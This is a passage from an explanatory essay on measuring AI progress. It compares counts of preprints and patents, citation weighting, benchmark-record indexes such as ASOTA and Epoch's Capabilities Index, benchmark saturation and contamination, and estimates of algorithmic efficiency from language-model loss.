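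The number of prolific submitters had been growing quickly, though. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) reports that mathematics preprints were up by 33.5 per cent in the first eight months of 2026. The number of authors with at least five submissions rose by 81.6 per cent, and the number with at least ten rose by 170.1 per cent. A limit on prolific submitters therefore affects the group that grew fastest.

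The limit creates a break in the series for anyone using arXiv as a data source. A slowdown after October 2026 could mean that researchers had less to report, or that they were combining several small results in one paper to stay within the limit. Computer science already had a similar break. The Decoder, a news site, reported that arXiv had never officially accepted review articles and position papers, but that moderators let some through at their discretion until a wave of AI-generated ones led arXiv to tighten its practice. The change did not affect ordinary research papers, but a count of all computer science submissions covers a different mix of papers before and after it.

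### Which patents to count

The same invention can enter the statistics several times. An inventor files an application, which the patent office normally publishes after 18 months, and if the office approves it, it grants a patent. Because a patent is valid only in the territory where it was issued, a company may file in a dozen countries, and these filings together form a patent family. Counting applications gives the most up-to-date figures but includes inventions that examiners later reject. Counting granted patents excludes those but adds a delay. Counting families comes closest to one entry per invention.

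Google first filed for a patent on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in May 2017. It published the research paper in June and obtained its first American patent in October 2019, followed by others from the same original filing. A count of grants therefore includes the transformer several times, starting more than two years after the paper. A count of families, which groups patents from the same original filing, includes it once and gives it the same weight as a minor change to a photo-editing program.

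Somebody also has to decide which patents concern AI. There are three usual methods:

- A keyword search is easy to repeat but misses patents that describe a neural network without using the chosen words. It also finds patents that mention AI only in passing.
- Patent offices assign technical classifications to every document, and researchers can count those related to AI. The classifications depend on examiners' judgement, and offices revise them as technology changes.
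- Researchers can train a program on examples of AI patents and other patents, then let it sort the rest.

Douglas and Verstyuk combined the first two methods. They searched Espacenet, the European Patent Office's public database, for "artificial intelligence", took the ten leading classifications and counted patent families by earliest publication date.

The United States Patent and Trademark Office used the third method for its AI patent dataset, which covers American patents and published applications since 1976. Its program looks for eight technologies, including machine learning, computer vision, specialised hardware, and planning and control. The office counted about 30,000 AI patent applications in 2002 and more than 60,000 in 2018, when they made up nearly 16 per cent of all applications. Stanford HAI, using a European database and a narrower definition, attributes only about 16,000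 AI patent grants to the United States in 2024. Part of the gap is due to rejected applications, but much of it probably comes from differing definitions of AI.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents, counted nearly 340,000 AI patent families and more than 1.6 million scientific papers from the 1950s to the mid-2010s. Between 2010 and 2016 the ratio of papers to patent families fell from 8:1 to 3:1, so patents grew about 16 percentage points a year faster than papers. WIPO interpreted this as a shift from theory to commercial use. On that reading, patents can grow rapidly without rapid discovery, because companies may be patenting applications of ideas that researchers have already published.

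### Delays, court rulings and subsidies

The delay between invention and publication distorts the growth rate of patent counts only when growth speeds up or slows down, or when patent offices change how long they take. If patents grow by a steady 25 per cent a year and all appear 18 months late, the published figure is always about 28 per cent below the true one, so both grow at the same rate. The delay also leaves the most recent years incomplete, so the latest patent figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 report are for 2024.

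Patent offices can themselves be a source of error. Griliches traced a decline in American patent grants in the 1970s to tight budgets at the Patent Office, which slowed the processing of applications. Some observers had taken the decline as a sign that the country was running out of inventions. Griliches also attributed the long fall in patents per dollar of research spending to a change in what a patent represents, not to diminishing returns. Such a change would make patent counts track knowledge less closely, and it took place over decades, the timescale on which Douglas and Verstyuk's fit depends.

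Court rulings can change the number of patents even if the number of inventions stays the same. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), a case about patents on using a computer as an intermediary to settle financial trades, the United States Supreme Court ruled that an abstract idea does not become patentable by being carried out on an ordinary computer. Examiners then rejected many more software patent applications on these grounds, until new guidance in 2019 made such rejections less common. In 2025 a federal appeals court applied the same reasoning to machine learning and held that using a generic method on a new kind of data isn't enough for a patent.

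The effect of the *Alice* decision is hard to see in worldwide patent figures. Douglas and Verstyuk found that patents have grown unusually quickly since 2012, a period that includes the decision. American courts affect only part of the global total, and applicants can often rewrite an application to emphasise a technical improvement. The effect would be much larger in a study that used American patents alone.

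Government policy in China has had far more influence on the total number of AI patents. Stanford HAI counts 3,866 AI patents granted worldwide in 2010 and 131,121 in 2024, doubling about every two years and nine months. China accounted for 74.2 per cent of the 2024 figure, up from less than 20 per cent about a decade earlier. Chinese local governments long paid people to apply for patents, and patents could help companies qualify for lower taxes. In 2021 the national patent office ordered an end to these payments within months, and to all patent subsidies by 2025.

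Assuming China accounted for a fifth of all AI patents granted in 2010, the number granted elsewhere rose from about 3,100 that year to 33,100 in 2024, doubling about every four years. That is still rapid, but a third slower than the worldwide rate. It would be wrong to attribute all of the difference to subsidies, because China's AI research also expanded enormously over the same period. Chinese institutions contributed to 41 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

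### Discoveries that companies keep secret

A patent gives its holder exclusive rights to an invention, but the holder has to describe it well enough for a specialist to reproduce it. For many advances in machine learning, this exchange isn't worthwhile. A company that finds a better way to train a model can use it inside its data centres, where competitors can't see it. If the company patented the method, competitors could read about it, and the company would struggle to prove that they were using it. A research paper discloses the same information without giving the company any legal protection.

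The leading laboratories have become more secretive. Of the 95 notable AI models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, according to Stanford HAI, whereas in 2020 roughly as many developers published the code as withheld it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, amount of training data or training time of some of their most resource-intensive models. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models released in 2025, but only 11.5 per cent of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' affiliations are known.

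Secrecy lowers the count where much of the progress takes place. Growing secrecy makes progress look slower than it is, while subsidies and easier writing make it look faster. These errors may partly cancel in the total, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly or to keep doing so.

### Weighting by citations

The standard remedy is to give more weight to work that later authors cite. In the simplest version, every paper or patent counts once for existing and once more for each citation:

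weighted count = Σ (1 + cᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the number of citations item i has received. A hundred papers with 500 citations in total count as 600, and a hundred uncited papers count as 100.

In the best-known test of patent counts, the economist Manuel Trajtenberg studied computed tomography scanners, which build images of the body from X-rays. In 1990 he compared patent counts with separate estimates of how much hospitals and patients had gained from each improvement. Counts weighted by citations followed those gains closely over time, while plain counts followed research spending instead, which is one reason some economists treat plain counts as a measure of effort.

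Counting citations filters out patents filed only to collect a subsidy reasonably well, since hardly anyone cites them. Stanford HAI found that 44 per cent of Chinese AI patents receive no citations, compared with 19 per cent of American ones. American patents receive 51.9 per cent of all citations to AI patents, and Chinese patents receive 29.8 per cent.

The report contrasts the American share of patent citations, 51.9 per cent, with the American share of patents, 12.1 per cent, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. The citation figure covers patents from 2010 to 2024, while the 12.1 per cent is for 2024 alone. The American share of patents was 42.8 per cent in 2015, and patents from that time have had longer to be cited. Inventors everywhere also tend to cite patents from their own country, and American law requires applicants to disclose relevant earlier work that they know of.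 American patents would therefore receive more citations even if they were no better.

Weighting papers by citations only partly solves the problem of papers that take little effort to write. A paper that nobody reads adds only one to the total, but each of its references adds one to the weight of an earlier paper, so many weak papers together increase the weighted count of the good ones. Language models may also change what researchers cite. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers who adopted the models cited somewhat newer work and were 11.9 per cent more likely to cite books.

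Reference lists were growing longer even before language models became common. Bekkerman and colleagues report that the average list in computer science papers on arXiv grew from 682 words in 2015 to 1,261 in 2025. If the number of papers doubles and each cites twice as many others, the total number of citations quadruples. A count of papers weighted by citations would then grow faster than a plain count, whether or not the work had improved.

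Analysts usually correct for citation inflation by dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. This works for comparing countries or laboratories within one year, but the corrected total only tracks the number of papers over time. If a year has N papers with an average of c̄ citations each, they have N · c̄ citations in total, and dividing by c̄ leaves N. Counting only the most-cited 1 per cent of papers has the same flaw, because that group grows exactly as fast as the total, and a list of the top 100 can't grow at all. To measure growth, an analyst has to decide how much of the rise in citations is inflation and how much reflects better work, which can't be determined from citations alone.

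Weighting by citations makes delays worse, because a new paper has had no time to collect any. Most AI patents that are cited receive their first citation after two to three years. Researchers can treat all years equally by counting only the citations received within a fixed period, such as three years from publication, but then they can't assess the last three years. Computing power for AI has recently tripled in a single year, so a measure that runs three years late is of little use for studying current progress.

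Citation counts also miss work that a company never published or that a court ruling discouraged it from patenting. According to Stanford HAI, companies contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, while their share of notable models continued to grow.

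## The case for an index of benchmark records

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A company that keeps its training method secret usually still announces its benchmark scores, so benchmark records can reflect advances that papers, patents and citations miss. Records measure what systems can do, not how much people have written about them as counts of papers and patents do, so publishing many weak papers doesn't raise a record. Records are also up to date, because developers publish scores on the day they release a model.

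### Why one benchmark is not enough

A single benchmark measures a narrow range of ability. Douglas and Verstyuk's image classification series combines results from the annual ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017, with later records up to 2023. It measures top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the right label is among a program's five best guesses.

The winning program scored about 72 per cent in 2010 and about 98 per cent in 2017. Starting from 72 per cent, accuracy can rise by at most 39 per cent. Over the same seven years, the production function predicts that output almost doubles if computing power grows by 35 per cent a year and labour by 3 per cent. The apparent growth of the series therefore depends heavily on how the scores are rescaled before taking logarithms. Today the test measures little progress because most new models score close to the ceiling, as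 *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out.

Newer benchmarks can go from too hard to too easy within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test made up of interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 per cent. OpenAI later reported 99.9 per cent for its model GPT-6 Astra, and in November the updated GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, which ARC Prize verified.

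OpenAI's 100 per cent came from a test setup adapted to its own models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026). *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on that setup. The choice of setup changed one model's score by about 30 points and determined which company held the record.

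### How the ASOTA index works

Douglas and Verstyuk link thousands of benchmarks in one index, much as the S&P 500 combines the share prices of many companies. When one benchmark reaches its ceiling, progress on others can still move the index.

The data come from Papers with Code, a free website that listed the best published results in machine learning. Each benchmark in the index pairs a task with a dataset, such as translating English into German on a test set from 2016. The database begins in 1998, but the index starts in 2009, when 50 benchmarks were available. By November 2024, when the data were downloaded, there were 8,858. Only 1,106 had ten or more results, so most had attracted little competition.

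The calculation runs day by day. It starts with the improvement over the previous record, which the authors define in two ways:

improvement = new score / old record − 1, where higher scores are better

improvement = 1 − new score / old record, where lower scores are better

They then average the day's improvements, giving each benchmark a weight equal to the number of results it has received so far. A gain on a popular benchmark therefore counts for more than the same gain on one that few people use. Next, they multiply the average by a ratio:

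daily growth = average improvement × (benchmarks improved today / benchmarks added in the past year)

Finally, they calculate each day's index by multiplying the previous day's index by one plus that day's growth. They publish the logarithm of the index, adjusted to equal 1 in 2009.

An invented example with three benchmarks, all added within the past year, shows the arithmetic:

| Benchmark | Old record | New result | Improvement | Results so far |
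|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (accuracy) | 80% | 84% | 5% | 8 |
| B (error rate) | 20% | 18% | 10% | 2 |
| C (accuracy) | 60% | none today | none | 5 |

The weighted average improvement is (8 × 5 + 2 × 10) / 10 = 6 per cent. Two benchmarks improved and three are less than a year old, so the index grows by 6 × 2/3 = 4 per cent, from 1 to 1.04, and its natural logarithm rises by 0.039. If the index grows by another 4 per cent the next day, it reaches 1.0816.

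The size of an improvement depends on whether a benchmark reports accuracy or errors. If a program's accuracy rises from 98 to 99 per cent, it has improved by about 1 per cent. Measured by errors, the same change is an improvement of 50 per cent, because the error rate has fallen from 2 to 1 per cent.

The printed formulas also define the old record as the highest score so far even for benchmarks where lower is better, when they should use the lowest. Suppose the error rates on a benchmark are 10, then 5, then 6 per cent. The third result is worse than the second, but the formula counts it as a 40 per cent improvement because it compares it with 10. This may be only a slip in the write-up, but if the index was calculated with the printed formulas, it includes progress that did not happen.

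Records on closely related benchmarks can also fall together. Each Atari video game counts as a separate benchmark, so a single paper about a game-playing program can break many records at once. Douglas and Verstyuk label ten jumps on their chart and give an Atari game as the example for three of them, including one in which 15 records fell.

### How new benchmarks affect the index

Douglas and Verstyuk intend the index to reflect new benchmarks as well as better scores on old ones. They describe the ratio as a comparison of new or updated benchmarks with the number added over the past year. By that description, adding a benchmark raises the index. If a fourth benchmark, D, joined the three in the example and counted as an update with an average gain, the day's growth would be 6 × 3/4 = 4.5 per cent instead of 4.

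Under the printed formula, adding D instead lowers growth at first, to 6 × 2/4 = 3 per cent. D's first result adds one to the number of recent benchmarks but nothing to the number of improvements, because it has no earlier record to beat. A year or so later, A, B and C are no longer recent. If D is the only benchmark added in the past year, the same improvements on A and B make the index grow by 6 × 2/1 = 12 per cent.

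Over longer periods, adding benchmarks raises the index under the printed formula too, because each one becomes another record to break. Suppose researchers add 1,000 benchmarks every year and improve the record on each existing one by 5 per cent a year. In the first year, the index grows by about 5 per cent. By the fifth year there are 5,000 benchmarks to improve but still only 1,000 recent ones, so the index grows by about 25 per cent, even though progress on each benchmark is no faster.

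The number of benchmarks rose from 50 to 8,858 in about 15 years, doubling roughly every two years. If that growth was steady, about 29 per cent of all benchmarks were less than a year old at any time, and the index would grow about 3.4 times as fast as the average benchmark improved. If the index doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, the average benchmark would then have improved by only 7 or 8 per cent a year, close to the growth rate of papers and patents. This estimate is rough because the number of benchmarks probably did not grow steadily, but it suggests that much of the index's growth may come from how it is constructed.

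The ratio can also make a slowdown look like progress. If researchers created fewer benchmarks but kept improving the old ones, the index would speed up. If nobody added a benchmark for a year, the formula would divide by zero. The authors also calculated a version that divides by all benchmarks ever added, which avoids this problem. They preferred using only the past year because obsolete benchmarks would otherwise permanently lower the index.

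### The Epoch Capabilities Index

For the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), researchers at Epoch AI estimate each model's capability from its benchmark scores instead of adding up improvements. They adapted the method from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who sat different exams.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each model m has one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which is unrelated to the α of the production function. The predicted score is

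score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. As capability rises, the predicted score follows an S-shaped curve that flattens near 100 per cent. The slope determines how quickly this happens. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
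| Slope | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Expected score at a capability of 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at a capability of 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points of capability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability more sharply, but becomes uninformative sooner. By the equation, a model that scores 99 per cent on it has a capability of about 167, and one that scores 99.9 per cent has about 178. An error of less than one percentage point could therefore change the estimate by 11 points, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent.

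The method can compare two models that nobody has tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores connect them. If an old model was tested on benchmark 1, a new model on benchmark 2 and a third model on both, the third model's scores show how much harder benchmark 2 is. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The current version uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The statistical procedure has also changed since the paper and now produces a range of plausible values for each model as well as a best estimate.

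The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI therefore fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It makes no sense to say that a model at 165 is 10 per cent more capable than one at 150. A new benchmark doesn't automatically raise scores the way it can with the ASOTA index, although existing scores may shift slightly when the researchers refit the statistical model.

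### What the Epoch index shows

The calculation does not use a model's release date or the computing power that went into it, so the method does not force scores to rise over time. They have still risen steadily. Epoch AI finds that the best score has climbed by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this feature improved by 6 points a year.

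GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. But small leads mean little. The 90 per cent range for Fable 5, 159 to 166, almost completely overlaps the range for GPT-5.5 Pro, which was released seven weeks earlier.

One way to test an index is to see whether it predicts data that were not used to build it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its capability estimates with time horizons, which the evaluation group METR measures by how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete. The paper fitted a line to about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest. The estimates predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science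 questions, and a median of 0.62 for the 18 benchmarks with enough data. A few benchmarks did better than the index, but on far fewer models.

The index also offers a way to estimate algorithmic efficiency. For models that share a design and training method, the authors assume that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k · ln(training compute) + b

Better algorithms raise b, so a model needs less computing power to reach the same capability. The estimate of k, based on three generations of Meta's Llama models, is 0.168, and the estimated rise in b among the leading models is 0.297 a year. The computing power needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

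At that rate, efficiency doubles in less than five months, compared with about nine months in the GPT-2 measure that Cunningham and colleagues reported. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no gain to a factor of 50 a year. One generation of Llama models implied a fourfold yearly gain and another a twentyfold gain. An economist who used the estimate to calculate returns to research could therefore get almost any answer.

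A single number also hides differences between models. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Claude models have generally done better on programming tests than their overall capability would predict, and worse on tests that involve images. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking. If Epoch AI split one benchmark into two similar halves, that benchmark would count twice without any new data.

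People also dispute whether equal steps on the scale represent equal progress. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability*, a forum post, objects that these intervals come from the modelling assumptions, much as they do with IQ, and that the choice of benchmarks depends on which models exist. This matters for claims that progress has sped up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the speed of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, but its detection method also reported an acceleration 38 per cent of the time, on average, in artificial data that had none.

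The main drawback of Epoch AI's index for testing a production function over decades is its short history. The scores behind its trend begin in February 2023, while the ASOTA index goes back to 2009 and includes vision and game-playing programs as well as language models.

### Saturation

Both indexes need a supply of benchmarks that can still separate the best models. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark usually saturates within one to three years. Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 text-based benchmarks for language models, most of which appear regularly in developers' reports, and found that 29 were highly saturated, including 14 in the most saturated category.

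They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each benchmark with the uncertainty in that gap:

saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

The result is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are far apart. A result of 0.7 or more counts as high. The standard error shrinks as a test gets longer, but Akhtar and colleagues didn't want test length to dominate the result, so they used the square root of the number of questions, which treats a test with 10,000 questions as if it had 100.

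This choice has a large effect on the saturation score. Suppose the best model scores 90 per cent on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 88. With the square root of the number of questions, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points and the saturation score is 0.82, which is high. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points and the saturation score is practically zero. The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated therefore depends partly on how much weight the formula gives to long tests. The finding that larger tests are less saturated also follows in part from the formula.

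By this measure, a benchmark counts as saturated even if the five best models all score only about 30 per cent and most of the task remains unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that a new type of model can end it. They also point out that saturation can be good news, since on a well-designed test it may mean that models have mastered the task.

Benchmarks tend to saturate as they age, although the trend was not statistically significant. Of those less than two years old, 43 per cent were saturated, compared with 55 per cent of those more than five years old. Tests written by experts lasted longer than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced ones were also older.

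### Contamination and selective reporting

A score can rise without any gain in ability if the test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Keeping the questions secret may help. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests, but only eight of their 60 benchmarks were private, and saturation is not a direct measure of contamination. Developers can also tune a model to the style of a well-known test without seeing the questions.

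Selective reporting is another source of error, because developers choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. The ASOTA index has no such check beyond what Papers with Code provided.

An index of records is especially vulnerable to inflated scores, because a record is the highest of many results and so keeps any error that raised it. If a contaminated model scores 95 per cent when its true ability is 85, the index rises immediately, and an uncontaminated model that later scores 90 per cent adds nothing. The ECI can recover from such an error, because it estimates each model's capability from several benchmarks and researchers can refit it with corrected data.

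### Benchmark scores and real work

Even accurate scores may be a poor guide to what a model can do outside a test. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two were roughly tied at the top of the ECI.

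A 17-point gap between models with the same index score suggests that the benchmarks don't measure some abilities that matter at work. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important findings. Few benchmarks test this kind of judgement, because problems with one correct answer are much easier to grade. But the tasks all came from one organisation, so the gap could be smaller or even reversed in another line of work.

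A constant gap between how well models perform on tests and how well they perform at real work would not distort the index's growth rate. But if developers increasingly train for benchmarks, scores rise faster than usefulness and the index overstates progress.

### The closure of Papers with Code

Papers with Code, the database behind the ASOTA index, no longer exists in its original form. Its owner, Meta, shut it down without notice on 24 and 25 July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026), a page from a rival tracker of benchmark results. The site had 9,327 leaderboards at the time. Within days, its address led to a page of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. On Hugging Face's forum, Arnaud wrote in *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration* that neither company's team seemed to have explained the change or what would happen to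 the data.

Copies of the old database survive on GitHub and Hugging Face, but Coursera notes that they contain no results added since July 2025. Douglas and Verstyuk downloaded the data for their index eight months before the closure, so researchers can still check the published index. But they can't extend it to cover the reasoning models and rapid gains of 2026.

In 2026 Niels, an engineer on Hugging Face's open-source team, announced an effort to rebuild the site. AI agents read papers and generate the leaderboards, and Niels checks the results. The first version covers only prominent papers already known to contain record results, in areas such as object detection and speech recognition.

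Restarting the website with a database of record-breaking papers is sensible, but the new data don't directly continue the old. The database leaves out the ordinary results that determined each benchmark's weight in the ASOTA index. Every benchmark would also look new unless the developers recorded when people first used it, which matters because the index's formula divides by the number of new benchmarks. An economist who joined the two databases without correcting for these differences could mistake the change of source for a change in the pace of research.

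## The case for language-model scores

People have to write the questions for a benchmark, and it becomes less useful as models learn to answer nearly all of them. Language models can also be tested on existing text, without anyone writing questions. Researchers hide the next word, check how much probability the model gave to it, and move on to the word after that. Developers train language models on the same exercise, so the score measures the ability that training directly improves.

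### Loss and perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every word that could come next. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If the model gave probability p to the word that actually follows, its loss on that word is −ln(p). The loss is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows as p shrinks. Researchers average the loss over the whole text and often convert it into perplexity:

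perplexity = e^(average loss)

In this invented example, two models see the word "Heavy" and have to predict the rest of "Heavy rain fell all night".

| Next word | Older model: probability | Older model: loss | Newer model: probability | Newer model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| fell | 0.125 | 2.08 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| all | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| night | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
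| Average loss | | 1.39 | | 1.04 |
| Perplexity | | 4.0 | | 2.8 |

A perplexity of 4 means that the older model was as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words.

Loss can show improvements that exam scores would not. If a model raises the probability of the right word from 1 to 10 per cent, it will usually still answer wrongly, but its loss on that word falls by 2.3. Testing models on the same text also allows comparisons over many years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank because researchers had long tested language models on them.

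The third advantage is that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Ho and colleagues start from a scaling law of this form:

loss = E + c₁/N^a + c₂/D^b

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the amount of training text. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every word people write. Economists can use the law to estimate how much improvement to expect from scale alone and attribute anything beyond that to better methods.

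### The Penn Treebank record

Douglas and Verstyuk's language-modelling series records the best perplexity on the Penn Treebank. They date the series from 2014 to 2021 and count nine observations, one more than there are calendar years. They converted perplexity to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better, then took the logarithm of the result, but they don't give the conversion formula.

The formula greatly affects the growth rate. If the best perplexity falls from 60 to 20, a score of 1/perplexity triples, a score of 1 − perplexity/100 doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, and a score of 1 − perplexity/1,000 rises by only 4 per cent. The first version has the clearest meaning, because 1/perplexity is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right word, and its logarithm is the loss with a minus sign. The R² of 0.71 for this series therefore measures how well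 the production function fits nine numbers rescaled in one particular way.

The Penn Treebank record became less informative as developers changed how they train models. The standard version of the dataset has about a million words of newspaper text, which is tiny by current standards. Researchers used to train a model on one part of it and test the model on another, so a new record meant somebody had found a better way to learn from a small sample. Later developers trained general-purpose models on huge collections of web text and tested them on the Treebank without further training. Such a score also depends on how much text the model was trained on and how closely that text resembled the newspaper articles.

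Perplexity also depends on small choices in testing, such as how a program splits text into tokens and how much of the preceding text the model can see. Ho and colleagues warn that researchers may have made more favourable choices over time, but they think the measured improvements are too large to be explained this way. Developers of commercial models now rarely report perplexity on old public texts, and many don't give outsiders the probabilities needed to calculate it.

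### From loss to algorithmic efficiency

A lower loss can come from using more computing power in training or from better methods. To separate the two, researchers compare how much computing power models from different years needed to reach the same loss. If a 2020 model needed 8 units and a 2022 model needed 1, algorithmic efficiency rose eightfold, which is three doublings in 24 months.

Exact matches of this kind are rare, so Ho and colleagues fitted an equation to many models at once. They assumed that better methods work as if they made a model larger and its training text longer, by a constant percentage each year:

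effective N = N · e^(g₁ · years)

effective D = D · e^(g₂ · years)

They substituted these effective quantities for the real ones in the scaling law and estimated g₁ and g₂ from the data. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so the two growth rates can be added. If better methods doubled effective size every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, they would halve the compute needed for a given loss every 8 months.

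The data came from about 200 papers and 25 evaluations the team ran itself. Of more than 400 models, about 231 had all the necessary information, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper. The team compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its score from the others. The preferred version predicted the omitted scores with an R² of about 0.91.

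By this estimate, the computing power needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is close to the nine months that Cunningham and colleagues found for matching GPT-2. The interval is wide, though. At the short end, the computing power needed falls by a factor of about 6.3 a year, and at the long end by a factor of about 1.8.

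If the trend held from 2014 to 2023, better methods improved predictions about as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. The computing power used for training grew about a million-fold over the same years, so scale contributed more. Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in predictions between scale and algorithms. A Shapley value is the average of what a factor adds over every order in which the factors could be introduced. Scale accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement, and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

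Better algorithms contributed a larger share of the performance gain in the early years. They accounted for about 41 per cent of the gain between a 2012 model and a 2016 model, but only about 7 per cent between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. Ho and colleagues found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed, so they think the most likely reason is that spending on computing power accelerated.

Ho and colleagues point out two weaknesses in the 22,000-fold figure. Nothing in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000 times, and new methods arrived alongside bigger budgets, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate. Versions of the equation in which the scaling exponents changed over time predicted the omitted scores almost equally well, with an R² of 0.88 to 0.91. The researchers therefore could not rule out that better methods help large models more than small ones.

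### Where the measured gains come from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this possibility by training models. They took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same loss. Most replacements changed the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM, cut it by a factor of 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings, because some improvements overlap.

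They added estimates from other research for improvements they had not tested, such as better data, which brought the total to about 76 times, far below 22,000. They then compared transformers with LSTMs at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of 352 times.

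Changes in how developers divide a training budget between model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and they also matter more at large scale. With the remaining improvements, the total is about 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The 22,000-fold estimate is 6.5 times larger than this total.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 2.1 times a year, which halves the required computing power about every 11 months and is well within Ho and colleagues' interval. Their explanation differs more, because they find that most of the gain was available only to developers whose training budgets kept growing. They estimate that at a small fixed budget, algorithms might have improved by only about 20 times in a decade, less than the 32 times they attribute to hardware.

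When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory adopts a new design that is 10 times as efficient as the old one for small models and 100 times as efficient for large ones. If it then trains larger models, its efficiency relative to the old design rises tenfold without any further discovery. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar case with transformers that use only part of the network for each word. The efficiency of a series of ever larger models of this kind rises by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

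An economist who puts such an efficiency series into the Jones equation would therefore count some growth in computing power as growth in knowledge, which would distort an estimate of returns to research. The size of the distortion is uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, and better tuning of the LSTMs could reduce it. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for the link between scale and measured efficiency may cut the 22,000-fold estimate by about a factor of ten, to roughly 2,200. That is not far from their own total.

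### Scores at a given price

All these estimates cover only training, but developers can also improve results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, as they do with reasoning models. A benchmark record may then rise because each answer used more computing power.

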